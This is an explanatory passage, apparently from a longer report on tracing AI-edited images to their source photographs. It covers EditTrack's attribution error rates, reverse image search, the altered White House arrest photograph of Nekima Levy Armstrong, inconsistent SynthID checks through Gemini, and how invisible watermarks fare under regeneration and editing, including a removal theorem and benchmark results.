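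The classifier detected 91 of the 100 FireFlow edits and correctly attributed 83 to an unseen model. But it wrongly linked 87 of the 400 negative test pairs, or about 22%, compared with 1% in the main test. It attributed 84 of these to an unseen model and three to Step1X-Edit. This version is therefore still fairly reliable when it attributes an edit to a specific editor, but much less so when it attributes one to an unseen model.

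The false-link rate was also more than twice the developers' 10% target, possibly because the validation set had no pairs like the fourth group of negatives, where the suspicious image is AI-edited but unrelated to the base image. This is only a guess, since the published results don't break the 87 errors down by group. Whatever the cause, a threshold that works on one collection of pairs may be badly wrong for another.

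### From a verdict to a probability

How much a positive result should change the photographer's mind depends on how likely the link was beforehand:

P = p · d / (p · d + (1 − p) · f)

Here p is the probability before the test that her photograph is the source, d is the share of true edits the test detects, f is the false-link rate, and P is the probability after a positive result. The table uses d = 0.978 and f = 0.01 for known editors, and d = 0.91 and f = 0.2175 for the unseen-editor test.

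| Probability before the test | After a positive result, known editors | After a positive result, unseen editor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 81% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 32% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 4% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.0004% |

A positive result is strong evidence if the photographer already has good reason to suspect the painting, perhaps because it appeared the day after she refused someone a licence. But using EditTrack to search a million photographs would produce about 10,000 false links at the 1% error rate, and more than 200,000 in the unseen-editor setting, so it can't replace a search method.

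EditTrack could be useful for checking the top ten candidates from a search. At a 1% error rate, ten comparisons would produce a false link about one time in ten. But the top candidates would all be lookalikes of an AI-edited image, and the tests didn't include pairs like that, so the real rate could be much higher.

### Several edits in a row

People often edit a picture more than once, perhaps using one editor to paint a boat blue and another to add a storm. EditTrack repeats only a single edit by a single editor, and its evaluation includes only single edits.

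With five editors there are 25 possible sequences of two edits and 125 of three. Trying them all would take more computation, but the larger problem is that the examiner doesn't have the intermediate picture and so can't caption it. EditTrack might still identify the last editor from how that editor processes its own output, but that wouldn't be evidence of which photograph the sequence began with.

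Editors also damage pictures as the edits add up. In one example from *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026), Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 kept a scene largely intact for two rounds of corrections, but coloured speckles appeared in the third and spread across hair, clothing and background in the fourth and fifth. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes similar damage in a four-panel comic edited with Google's Nano Banana, where a girl's expression changed in the top-left panel after an edit aimed at the bottom-left one. The drift also differs between editors. In *EdiVal-Agent* (2025), Qwen-Image-Edit's pictures grew brighter over several turns, while GPT-Image-1 tended to make them darker than the input.

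Each round in these experiments used a new instruction, so they don't directly test whether an editor leaves its own output unchanged when given the same instruction twice. But unrequested changes like these make the result of a repeated edit match the first result less exactly.

Two face datasets contain sequences of edits. *Modelship Attribution* (2025) used three generators in turn to alter different parts of the same face, and found that later edits often overwrote the traces of earlier ones. *SEED* (2026) has 91,526 face images with a record of each edit and its order. Both test how well a method can reconstruct the sequence of edits, so neither measures how well it can link the final image to a particular source photograph.

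### Retired editors

Repeating an edit requires access to the editor. Anyone can keep a copy of the five editors used in EditTrack's tests, but companies run the most popular commercial editors on their own servers and replace them often. OpenAI scheduled gpt-image-1.5 to shut down on December 1, 2026, less than a year after the date of its only listed fixed version. Its successor, gpt-image-2, is due to shut down in February 2027. OpenAI promises at least three months' notice for image models, unless safety or legal concerns require a faster retirement, and says some developers may be able to arrange continued access. Google deprecated Gemini 3.1 Flash Image in October 2026, a little over four months after its general release, but did not announce a shutdown date.

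If the editor that made the painting no longer exists, the photographer has to rely on the much weaker unseen-editor test. She could avoid this by repeating the edit and saving the results while the editor is still available, but only if she already suspects the painting by then.

An editor that is still available under the same name may have changed. Google now automatically sends requests for two retired text models to their successors. If a company did this with an image editor, an examiner could repeat the edit with the wrong model. Developers can request dated snapshots of OpenAI's newer editors, as its page for *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* explains, but a dated snapshot can also change. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that one for gpt-image-2 gained support for transparent backgrounds in August 2026, though this probably has little effect on ordinary edits.

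A company could also build the test into its own service. In *Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics* (2026), an encoder network processes the customer's photograph before the generator uses it. Later, a decoder tries to recover the photograph from the generated image. The system runs the recovered photograph through the encoder and generator again and measures the average pixel difference between the result and the image in question. A small difference indicates that the image came from that service, and the recovered photograph shows what the customer uploaded. The examiner doesn't need a suspected source photograph, but the method works only if the service was already using the encoder when it made the image.

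### The cost of one comparison

With five editors, EditTrack needs ten new images per pair, plus the captions. According to ComfyUI Wiki's *Step1X-Edit* (2025), the Step1X-Edit editor takes about 22 seconds to make an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels, so the two images it makes for each pair take about 44 seconds. Comparing one painting with a million photographs would take a single graphics processor about 510 days with this editor alone.

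Commercial editors charge by the image. Grida's *GPT Image 2.5* estimates about $0.053 for a high-quality picture of the same size, excluding input costs. At that price, generating two images per comparison would cost about $105,000 for a million photographs. The photographer with one suspect would pay about 53 cents for ten images.

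## Reverse image search and the altered White House arrest photograph

EditTrack can only test a photograph that someone already suspects is the source. To find a candidate, people usually use a reverse image search engine, which takes a picture instead of words and returns web pages that contain the same picture or similar ones. In January 2026, reporters used several of these engines, along with other evidence, to link a doctored arrest photograph on the White House's X account to the original.

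### How the engines work

A reverse image search engine builds its index before anyone searches. A program called a crawler visits web pages and collects their pictures. The engine computes a short numerical description of each picture and stores it in the index with the address of the page. When a user uploads a picture, the engine describes it in the same way and lists the pictures with the closest descriptions, usually with the most similar first.

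Google, Bing and the Russian engine Yandex have each indexed tens of billions of images and answer in a few hundred milliseconds, according to *A Black Box Comparison of Machine Learning Reverse Image Search* (2023). Comparing every upload with all of them would take a lot of computation, so engines use shortcuts such as locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts numerical descriptions of images into groups so that similar pictures usually land in the same group. The engine then compares the upload only with pictures in its own group. If an image model has changed a picture enough to put it in a different group from its source, the engine never compares the two.

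Most search companies don't publish the details of how their engines match images, but *A Black Box Comparison of Machine Learning Reverse Image Search* lists SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, among Google's methods. SIFT finds distinctive points in a picture, such as the tip of a mast or the corner of a window, and describes the small patch around each one. These descriptions stay nearly the same if someone resizes or rotates the picture. Two pictures that share many such points in the same arrangement probably share a source. Editing one person's face doesn't change the points in the rest of the picture, but img2img redraws every patch and at high strength may leave few points that still match.

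### Copies and similar subjects

TinEye searches for copies of an image. According to its help pages, it computes a fingerprint from the uploaded picture without using file names or metadata. It can find cropped, resized, recoloured or slightly rotated versions, but it cannot recognise what a picture shows. If the photographer uploaded her harbour photograph, TinEye would normally return copies of it but not the other tourist's picture of the same boat.

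Google Lens, part of Google's reverse image search since 2022, also looks for similar subjects. If she uploaded the stormy painting, Lens might well return other paintings of boats in storms. SSCD and CLIP differ in much the same way.

A single reverse image search engine can return pages that contain the uploaded image, which suggest a common origin, and images that are only similar to it, which do not. Jones and Oyen (2022) separate these two kinds of result in *Abstract Images Have Different Levels of Retrievability Per Reverse Image Search Engine*.

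In its own comparison with Google, TinEye says that Google has the larger index but that TinEye returns fewer false matches, which is a self-interested claim. TinEye also keeps results from pages that have since disappeared and shows when it found each one. Users can sort matches by age, switch between the upload and a match to see what changed, or list the most heavily edited versions first. The dates record when TinEye's crawler found a copy, which may be long after someone posted it, so the oldest result is not necessarily the original.

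An empty result is weak evidence too. It means that TinEye's index contains no match, but TinEye warns that matches may exist elsewhere on the internet. The well-known engines search only the public internet, as Indicator notes in a guide for journalists who want to build private search engines. If the photographer had only emailed her picture to a client, no public engine could find it.

*EviScene* (2026), an AI agent that checks factual claims in images, is instructed to treat reverse-search results as unverified candidates and to conclude from a failed search only that the particular query found no matching trace.

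### How often searches succeed

Researchers have tested the engines in different ways. Jones and Oyen checked whether the top result for a photograph was a page that contained it. Bitirim (2022), in *Retrieval Effectiveness of Google on Reverse Image Search*, judged how many of Google's first 20 to 100 results were relevant to each of 25 pictures. *A Black Box Comparison* checked whether engines could identify the building, street or person in 24 images. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), a benchmark for detecting misinformation in videos, came closest to testing tracing, because it measured how often Google Lens found the original video behind an altered or misleading one.

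| Study | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Oyen | The first result contains the photograph | Google 82%, Yandex 83% |
| Bitirim | A result is relevant to the upload | 42% to 71% of Google's results, depending on the category |
| *A Black Box Comparison* | The engine identifies what the image shows | Google 65%, Bing 55%, Yandex 50% |
| *When Seeing Is Not Believing* | Any result is the original video | Google Lens 26% |

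The scores above 80% are for untransformed photographs. The differences between engines in *A Black Box Comparison* are also uncertain because the study used only 24 images. Although each engine had five attempts at each image, the ten-point gap between Google and Bing comes to about two and a half images. Google had come last and Yandex first in a 2019 test, and Google and Bing both improved noticeably between July and October 2022, so a published ranking may soon be out of date. The study excluded TinEye because TinEye cannot identify the content of an image, but finding a copy doesn't require that.

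The 26% success rate in the video test came from a generous procedure. The program submitted 16 frames from each video to Google Lens and collected the first ten results for each frame. A single correct address among up to 160 counted as success. Most searches still failed because engines tend to index a video's thumbnail or cover picture, not the frames inside it. Repeated text searches for the people, places and events in the video found the original up to 60% of the time. Still photographs are easier to index than video frames, so the 26% does not predict the success rate for them. But the advantage of text search probably carries over to news photographs, which usually show a named person at a known event and so give a searcher much more to type than a harbour painting does.

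In *Robustness of Reverse Image Search Engines in the Era of AI-generated Media*, Frick, Stein and colleagues (2025) report several shortcomings in the engines. They argue that both ordinary image processing and advances in generative AI increasingly challenge the engines, which need to become more resilient to AI-generated content if investigators are to keep relying on them.

### One arrest, two photographs

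On Thursday, January 22, 2026, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights attorney, over a protest that had interrupted a service at a church in St. Paul, Minnesota. According to the Journal's *FACT FOCUS*, an Associated Press fact check, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph of the arrest on X at 10:21 a.m. Eastern time, and the official White House account posted an altered version at 10:54 a.m. Levy Armstrong has a neutral expression in the photograph Noem posted but is sobbing in the White House version. The White House added a caption calling her a "far-left agitator" and gave no sign that the picture was altered. The post had roughly 2.5 million views by that afternoon, according to the Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*.

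Almost all of the changes were to Levy Armstrong. Dupré noted in *White House Uses AI to Alter Protester's Face So That She's Sobbing* that her closed mouth was now open and her bright pink lipstick was gone, while her pose, the agent and the background had stayed the same. The digital rights group EFF added that the edit had darkened her skin.

### How reporters established the link

Reporters had to work out where each version first appeared, whether both came from the same photograph, and which one showed what had happened.

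For The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI*, reporters ran both versions of the arrest photograph through several image search tools. The earliest copies they found led back to Noem's account for the calm version and to the White House's for the crying version. This was an easy search because the tools only had to find plain copies of two recent, widely shared pictures. Nobody had to find the calm photograph using only the altered one, although a search engine might have managed that too, because so much of the frame was unchanged.

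To show that both versions came from one photograph, reporters compared details that an editor had no reason to change. The Associated Press noted that the badge on the person behind Levy Armstrong and the lights shining through a curtain beside her head were in the same positions in both. Two photographs taken even a second apart would probably differ in such details, as the pictures of giraffes did in Steinebach's test of PhotoDNA.

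Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, laid one image over the other and concluded that the White House's version was manipulated. The fact-checking site Lead Stories did the same with the browser plugin InVID WeVerify and published the result as an animation that alternates between the two. In such an animation, only the parts that differ appear to move. This is the align-and-subtract procedure from image phylogeny, except that a person finds the differences by eye.

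The strongest evidence of the source may be the pixelation that someone added to the arresting officer's face in Noem's photograph. Lead Stories reported in *Fact Check* (Thompson, 2026) that the same pixelation appears unchanged in the White House's version. Whoever made the crying image therefore almost certainly started from a file that was already pixelated, and not from another frame or the untouched camera file. The match identifies the source photograph about as firmly as a comparison of two images can, but it doesn't prove that they downloaded Noem's post, since both offices could have received the same pixelated file from someone else.

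None of this establishes which version was altered. The badge, the lights and the pixelation would match just as well if Levy Armstrong had really wept and someone had removed the tears. The order of the posts favours Noem's version, but only weakly, because a government office could post an edited picture first and the original later. Reporters needed evidence from outside the pictures to determine which was the original.

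Jordan Kushner, who had an interest in the matter as one of Levy Armstrong's attorneys, told reporters that he was present at the arrest and that she was calm. The next day she released a video that her husband had filmed. *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (Brook and Raza, 2026) describes the video, which runs for more than seven minutes and shows her being handcuffed and walked to a government vehicle. She does not appear to cry at any point.

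The White House did not dispute the alteration. Asked about it, the press office referred reporters to an X post by Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, that included the words "The memes will continue." Spokeswoman Abigail Jackson posted a message mocking people who asked whether the picture was digitally altered. A senior official then confirmed to NBC News that the White House had modified the image, and called it a meme, according to Tech Newsday's *White House confirms altered image of Minnesota protester shared as meme* (2026). A publisher's admission is better evidence than any pixel comparison, but few people who trace images can expect one.

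### Which software made the edit

The evidence about which tool altered the photo was much weaker. Farid told CBS News that it wasn't clear how someone had altered the picture but that they had probably used AI (*White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*). According to EFF, the New York Times ran both versions through Resemble.AI's detector, which classed Noem's as real and found signs of manipulation in the White House's.

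The Times also asked two AI systems, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, to alter Noem's photograph, and each produced an image nearly identical to the White House's. This was an informal version of EditTrack's test. It supports the link between the two photographs, because a short request to a public tool was enough to turn one into a near copy of the other. But it could not show which tool made the White House's image, because two companies' tools gave almost the same result. Tools have little room to differ on a small, obvious edit such as adding tears.

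Google's tools add an invisible watermark called SynthID to the images they make or edit, and users can ask the Gemini chatbot to check a picture for it. The Intercept did so on the day of the post. Reporters uploaded the White House's file as saved from X, a copy of it that they had cropped and re-encoded, and Noem's photograph. They got three incompatible answers that day, which they describe in The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026):

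| Check | Did Gemini cite SynthID? | Verdict on the crying image |
|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Google AI had probably generated or modified it |
| Second, at Google's request | No | It was an authentic photograph |
| Third, less than an hour later | Yes | Google AI had not made it, though another company's AI might have |

The second answer is not evidence about the watermark. Gemini did not cite the detector, and it described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic, which fits Noem's picture but not the one the reporters had asked about. The first and third answers conflict, so either the first check found a watermark that wasn't there or the third missed a real one. The Intercept pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell which, because they had no easy way to look for the watermark except through Google's own tool.

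A detected watermark normally deserves more weight than a failure to detect one. EBU Spotlight, a verification service of the European Broadcasting Union, warns that SynthID detection can struggle with heavily compressed or edited files, and its staff saw it miss the watermark in a photograph of a screen. The first answer would therefore count for more, if it really came from the detector. But it also stated that someone had used the tools "to alter the subject's appearance", which a watermark reading wouldn't normally include and which Gemini probably inferred from seeing the two versions side by side. Readers can't easily separate a detector's reading from a chatbot's own interpretation when an answer mixes the two.

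Google never explained the discrepancy. A spokesperson said the company could not replicate the first result and asked for the exact files, which The Intercept supplied. Google then asked several times for the wording of the first prompt, which the reporters had not saved. Katelin Jabbari, a communications manager, said Google was "trying to understand the discrepancy", and later said she had nothing more to offer. On January 24, The Intercept changed the headline and text of its original article, which had relied on the first result.

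Six months later, a separate fault was reported in the same tool. For *Warning*, Schenk (2026) uploaded a real picture or video and an AI-generated one to Gemini, one after the other, in each of four chats. Every time, Gemini repeated its verdict on the first file when he asked about the second. Google told Lead Stories on July 16 that it had released a fix, and the site confirmed this in its tests. The fault doesn't neatly explain the January answers, because Gemini's first reply to The Intercept treated Noem's photograph differently from the other two files. But it does show that the chatbot could misreport the result of a working detector, so starting a new chat for each file was a sensible precaution.

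Even consistent SynthID results would have identified only the company whose software made the edit, not the source photograph. The link between the two photographs therefore did not depend on SynthID, and the inconsistent results did not weaken it.

### Without the original

The altered photograph was easy to trace largely because Noem had publicly posted the original on the same platform only 33 minutes earlier, and many people who saw the second picture had already seen the first. Levy Armstrong's name and the date were also enough to find the original by text search. The edit changed only part of the image, so the badge, the curtain and the pixelated face could still be compared. If a warship in a harbour doesn't noticeably change a perceptual hash, tears on a face probably wouldn't either, though the added caption might change it more.

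If the White House had asked for a watercolour of the arrest seen from across the room, overlaying it on Noem's photograph would have been useless. Reporters could still have found the photograph by searching for the event, but they would have had trouble showing that the watercolour came from it rather than from another frame or a written description alone.

The crying image had no visible watermark or label, and NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* reports that the change was apparent only by comparison with the earlier version, which Noem had posted. EFF concluded that without her post "we might not have known the reality of that arrest at all."

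A reverse image search could have made things worse by leading users to mistake the altered picture for the original. With no calm version in the index, it would have returned copies of the crying version, the oldest being the White House's own post. A user who sorted by date to find the original would have landed on an official government account, a plausible place to find one. The search would have correctly shown where the altered picture first appeared online while misleading the user about its source.

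Kushner's account and the video filmed by Levy Armstrong's husband could still have shown that she did not cry during the arrest, and a detector such as Resemble.AI's might still have flagged the face. That would probably have been enough for a newsroom to call the picture false, but it would not have identified the source photograph. The video also existed only because her husband had been there with a camera.

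Published fact checks probably make tracing look easier than it is. *AMMeBa* (2024), a large survey of fact checks about misleading images and other media, found that when fact-checkers mention a reverse image search, they almost always report that it succeeded. This is likely because writers rarely describe searches that found nothing. According to the survey, an unaltered original is compelling evidence of manipulation, but a wholly AI-generated image has no earlier version to find. So when a search finds no match for a suspicious picture, an investigator can't tell from the search whether the source is private, the edit was too heavy for the engine, or there was never a photograph.

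## Watermarks and model fingerprints after regeneration

A photographer can avoid some of the problems of searching by hiding an identifying number in the picture as an invisible watermark before publishing it. Anyone with the right decoder can then read the number from a copy without having the original in an index. The two tourists on the quay took nearly identical photographs, which are hard for a hash or an embedding to tell apart, but each file would contain a different number.

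A watermark can identify an image's source only if the number embedded in it survives later edits. Regeneration is a serious threat because an image model preserves a picture's appearance, and a good invisible watermark changes almost nothing about that appearance.

### A number hidden in the pixels

Many watermarks for existing photographs use two neural networks trained together. The encoder hides a message, a string of bits, in a photograph by making small changes to the pixels. The decoder estimates the message from a picture. During training, a program compresses, blurs or otherwise damages each marked picture before it reaches the decoder, so the encoder learns to hide the message in a form that survives such damage.

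The decoder returns a string of bits even for a picture with no watermark. If those bits behave like coin tosses, about half will match any given message by chance. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues therefore counted a 32-bit watermark as present only if at least 23 bits matched, which happens by chance about 1% of the time. Their paper, *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023), is the main theoretical work on how regeneration affects watermarks.

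Searching a registry of many photographs requires a stricter matching threshold than checking for one known message. With a 100-bit message, requiring 66 matching bits keeps the false match rate below 0.1% for a single comparison. In a registry of a million messages, that threshold would produce nearly 900 false links per query. Requiring 78 matching bits reduces this to about 0.008, and the decoder can still get 22 bits wrong. A 100-bit watermark can therefore identify one photograph among a million even after considerable damage. But published detection rates usually come from checks for a single known message, so a registry would find fewer photographs than those rates suggest.

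The coin-toss assumption can also fail. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing*, found that the decoder for one watermark, SSL, often matched more than 70% of the message on pictures with no watermark. A registry operator would therefore have to measure false matches on real photographs.

### Why faint signals disappear

Lu and colleagues tested which parts of a picture survive editing. They added a ring-shaped pattern to a picture's Fourier spectrum, which describes the picture as a sum of waves from broad to fine, then edited the picture with and without the pattern and compared the results. On average over 1,000 images, editing mostly removed patterns in the medium and fine waves but left those in the broad waves largely intact. Blurring had a similar effect, but JPEG compression did not.

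This is to be expected with img2img. The noise destroys fine detail, and the network that replaces it is unlikely to reproduce a faint pattern that doesn't affect what the picture shows.

A designer could put the watermark in an image's broad areas of brightness and colour, but people notice changes there more easily than in fine detail. Photographs marked with StegaStamp, one of the more robust watermarks that Lu and colleagues tested, had an average PSNR of 29.7 decibels, compared with 41.3 for the more fragile TrustMark. By this measure, StegaStamp alters a photograph more than the heavy WebP compression that Fu and colleagues tested.

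### The removal theorem

Zhao and colleagues asked whether a better-designed invisible watermark could avoid this problem. In a paper presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, they studied watermark removal by any process that encodes an image, adds random noise and reconstructs an image from the result. Running img2img on a photograph does the same thing, even when the user isn't trying to remove a watermark.

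They proved that, whatever detector someone uses afterwards,

miss rate ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − f) − LΔ/σ)

The miss rate is the share of marked pictures that the detector fails to recognise, and the false-positive rate, f, is the share of unmarked pictures that it reports as marked. Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

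Δ is the most that the watermark changes the picture, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values. L is the factor by which encoding stretches or shrinks that change. If a watermark changes a picture by 10 and its latent by 4, L is 0.4. σ is the standard deviation of the added noise. LΔ/σ is the ratio of the watermark's size after encoding to the size of the noise.

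The table applies the formula to a detector with a 1% false-positive rate.

| LΔ/σ | Lowest possible miss rate | Most marked pictures a detector can find |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.6% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 90.8% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 62.8% | 37.2% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 99.6% |

The proof resembles the argument about the two tourists' photographs, but it compares the marked and unmarked versions of one picture. The centres of the two clouds of noisy latents are at most LΔ apart. Only a latent's position along the line joining the centres helps to tell the clouds apart, so the problem reduces to deciding which of two overlapping bell curves a single number came from. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, gives the error rates of the best possible test. Several lines of the published proof divide the distance by σ² where the algebra gives σ, which looks like a slip and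 doesn't affect the theorem as stated.

The theorem can be used to estimate how strong a watermark would need to be. For img2img, with the source latent at full weight, σ is √(1 − ᾱ_t) / √ᾱ_t, the same factor as in OriPID's Lemma 1. At Hugging Face's default strength of 0.8, σ is about 5, so a detector could find 75% of marked pictures only if LΔ were at least 15. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 4,096 latent numbers with a typical size of about 1, so the watermark would have to change each of them by about 0.23, a sixth of the typical difference between two unrelated pictures. A larger picture spreads the same total change over more numbers, so at 512 by 512 pixels each number would have to change by about 0.12.

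Keeping the original file doesn't help a detector beat this limit. The proof compares one known photograph with its marked version, so it already covers a detector that has both.

A second theorem concerns picture quality. Suppose an image model can reconstruct the unmarked photograph to within a certain distance, and fails to do so with probability δ. Starting from the marked photograph, it will get within the same distance of the unmarked one, with a failure probability of at most

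e^((LΔ/σ)²) · √δ

If LΔ/σ is 1 and δ is one in 10,000, the limit is 2.7%. Losing a faint watermark therefore changes the picture very little, and a user may not notice the loss.

Zhao and colleagues also tested four watermarks on 500 photographs and 500 generated images. Regeneration removed the DwtDctSvd, RivaGAN and SSL watermarks from more than 99% of pictures. StegaStamp was much harder to remove, as the theorem would predict, because it changes the picture far more than the others.

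### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem limits how well a detector can find the watermark, but not other evidence about the source. If the regenerated picture still shows the red boat in the same place under the same clouds, a search or a careful comparison may link it to the photograph even though the watermark is gone.

L is also uncertain for real encoders. Zhao and colleagues found that the encoders they used shrank existing watermarks considerably, but some tiny, carefully chosen changes to a neural network's input can greatly change its output. A watermark designed to exploit this could have a large L and survive better. This would not help it survive a process that adds noise directly to the pixels.

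The theorem gives no minimum miss rate for editors that add no noise to the photograph, such as FLUX.2, so researchers have to measure whether a watermark survives the edit.

The theorem is restrictive only when Δ is small compared with the noise. A watermark that changes the picture's composition can have a Δ so large that the formula rules out almost nothing.

### Semantic watermarks such as Tree-Ring

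Semantic watermarks take this route. They allow large changes to the pixels as long as the picture still shows the content that the user asked for. The best-known example is Tree-Ring, which works with diffusion models:

1. Before generating a picture, the program puts a pattern of rings into the Fourier spectrum of the random starting noise.
2. The model turns the noise into a picture as usual, so the pattern influences the whole composition.
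3. To check a picture, a detector runs the diffusion process backwards, estimates the starting noise and looks for the rings.

The ring shape of a Tree-Ring watermark helps it survive rotations, crops and flips. Zhao and colleagues put pictures with this watermark through compression, blur, added noise and three kinds of regeneration. Detection stayed at or above 99.4% in every test, at a 1% false-positive rate.

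The drawback of this robustness is that Tree-Ring produces a visibly different picture from the one the model would have made without it. With the prompt "an astronaut riding a horse in Zion National Park", the marked and unmarked outputs are two different pictures of the astronaut. This hardly matters to someone who wants any good picture of an astronaut, but the photographer wants to mark the photograph she took, and generating a new boat from a caption would not do that.

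Tree-Ring therefore can't mark an existing photograph. ZoDiac, a related method, fits a marked latent to an existing picture, which again raises the question of how much the photograph may change.

### Benchmarks and a removal contest

Early watermark papers mostly tested watermarks against compression, cropping and similar damage, and each used its own tests. *WAVES* (2024) introduced a common set of 20 tests that included regeneration and deliberate attacks. It covered Stable Signature, Tree-Ring and StegaStamp, and exposed previously unrecognised weaknesses in all three, according to the survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025). Stable Signature and Tree-Ring mark only generated images, so a photographer could have used only StegaStamp of the three.

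Later in 2024, Lu and colleagues released W-Bench, which tested eleven watermarks for existing pictures and added AI editing and video generation to the tests. NeurIPS also hosted a contest that year to remove watermarks without spoiling the pictures. *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”* (Ding et al., 2025) reports that the five best teams in each track removed them from at least 89% of images on average. The contest measured deliberate removal by skilled people, so it doesn't show how often ordinary users remove a watermark by accident.

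*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) is the largest benchmark so far, combining 32 watermarks with 34 ways of damaging or removing them to produce more than 2.8 million processed images. Abud and colleagues also found that some methods that withstand ordinary distortions are highly vulnerable when someone adds a second watermark on top of the first. An editing service could do this without meaning any harm. For example, Google's editor Nano Banana adds its own SynthID watermark to every output (*Seeing the Edit*, 2026), so a watermarked photograph may come back with the editor's mark and only a damaged remnant of the photographer's.

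### Losing a watermark through ordinary editing

Most people edit photographs without thinking about watermarks. W-Bench reflects this kind of editing because it used ordinary editors and ordinary instructions on photographs from public collections. The table shows the share of watermarks that survived at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and the PSNR of the marked photographs before editing. A higher PSNR means a fainter watermark.

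| Watermark | PSNR | Light regeneration | InstructPix2Pix | UltraEdit, whole picture | UltraEdit, selected region | Video made from the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWTDCTSVD | 40.4 | 3.1% | 3.8% | 4.0% | 24.6% | 0.8% |
| TrustMark | 41.3 | 9.2% | 77.7% | 43.5% | 76.6% | 39.6% |
| StegaStamp | 29.7 | 91.1% | 93.7% | 51.2% | 98.8% | 30.9% |
| MBRS | 27.4 | 99.5% | 83.5% | 7.5% | 99.6% | 13.6% |
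| VINE-R | 37.3 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 86.9% | 100.0% | 36.3% |

Watermarks usually survived better when the user selected a region to edit, because the editor was supposed to leave the rest of the photograph alone. Without a selection, the editor often changed the background slightly, even when the instruction was about a single object. These changes could remove the watermark even when a person couldn't see them.

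Surviving one process doesn't reliably predict that a watermark will survive another. MBRS survived regeneration almost perfectly but was nearly erased by UltraEdit, while TrustMark did the reverse. The 99% scores don't conflict with the removal theorem, because the regeneration in this test was light, well below the default strength of 0.8, and its noise was small compared with those watermarks.

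VINE-R is Lu and colleagues' own method. They used blurring in training as a less computationally demanding substitute for AI editing, then fine-tuned the network on InstructPix2Pix itself. Its 97.5% on InstructPix2Pix is therefore a result for an editor used in training. The 86.9% for UltraEdit, which wasn't used in training, is a better estimate for an editor the designers haven't seen. The watermark that EditTrack tested did worse than this.

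In *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, Lee and Cho (2026) focused on edits not meant to remove the watermark. They tested eight watermarks that work through a diffusion model's starting noise. Most of these can mark only generated pictures, not existing photographs. Lee and Cho generated pictures from 100 captions and edited each in five ways, such as swapping an object or changing the style. They then applied seven further changes, such as compression or blur, one at a time. The table gives the range of average detection rates over five editors, at a false-positive rate of about 1%.

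| Watermark | After the edit | After the edit and a further change |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 63–80% | 36–47% |
| ZoDiac | 99–100% | 82–91% |
| PRC | 99–100% | 80–93% |
| HSTR | 100% | 93–97% |
| HSQR, TAG-WM, T2SMark, Gaussian Shading | 100% | 99–100% |

Tree-Ring, which had survived plain regeneration almost perfectly, did much worse than the others once a prompt changed the picture. The edits were substantial but not extreme, with average LPIPS distances of 0.19 to 0.28 from the marked pictures. For comparison, Fu and colleagues measured 0.27 for img2img at strength 0.50. Style transfer was most often the worst case, which is a problem for tracing a photograph that has been turned into an oil painting.

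Lee and Cho also edited pictures several times in a row. After five edits, detection of Tree-Ring had fallen from 98% to 6%, while five other watermarks were still at 100%. Those perfect scores hid a gradual loss, which Lee and Cho measured with

d′ = (m_w − m_u) / √((s_w² + s_u²) / 2)

Here m_w and s_w are the mean and standard deviation of the detector's scores for marked pictures, and m_u and s_u are the same for unmarked pictures. So d′ is the gap between the two means in units of the groups' typical spread. After the first edit, six of the watermarks kept between 56% and 70% of their original d′.

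A detection rate can hide this, as an invented example shows. If both groups of scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate detects a fraction Φ(d′ − 2.33) of marked pictures. Suppose d′ starts at 20 and each edit reduces it to 60% of its previous value.

| Edits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 12.0 | 7.2 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Marked pictures found | 100% | 100% | 98% | 60% | 22% |

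The real watermarks with high d′ held up better than this because they generally lost a smaller share with each later edit. But a user who sees 100% after testing a watermark on one or two edits still can't tell how much margin is left.

Newer instruction-based editors can do more damage to watermarks. *Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (2026) reports that edits with FLUX.1 Kontext, an earlier model from the company behind FLUX.2, destroyed watermarks even though the edits weren't intended to remove them. Training the decoder further on up to 3,200 edited pictures did not recover the messages. The paper concludes that the edit erases the information itself, which is reasonable, although retraining one decoder without success can't prove that no decoder would work.

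The same paper proposes changing the editor instead. Its method, SafeMark, trains the editor to follow the instruction while keeping the watermark readable, which raised detection to between 97.8% and 100% on FLUX.1 Kontext edits. Pictures without a watermark rarely acquired one. This would solve much of the photographer's problem if every editor used it. But she can't control which editor a stranger uses, and someone who wants to hide the source could choose one without SafeMark.

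*When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (2026) presents tables of watermark survival under AI editing that it describes as realistic but hypothetical, so they are not evidence of how any watermark performs.

Another approach is to design a more robust watermark. In *SpecGuard*, Alam, Islam and colleagues (2025) hide the message in an image's high-frequency components, which carry its finest detail, and report that it survives regeneration. This is surprising because Lu and colleagues found that image-editing models mostly erase those components. The removal theorem applies to fine and broad patterns alike, so if SpecGuard's message survives noising and denoising, it must be large enough relative to the noise.

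### How Google's SynthID works

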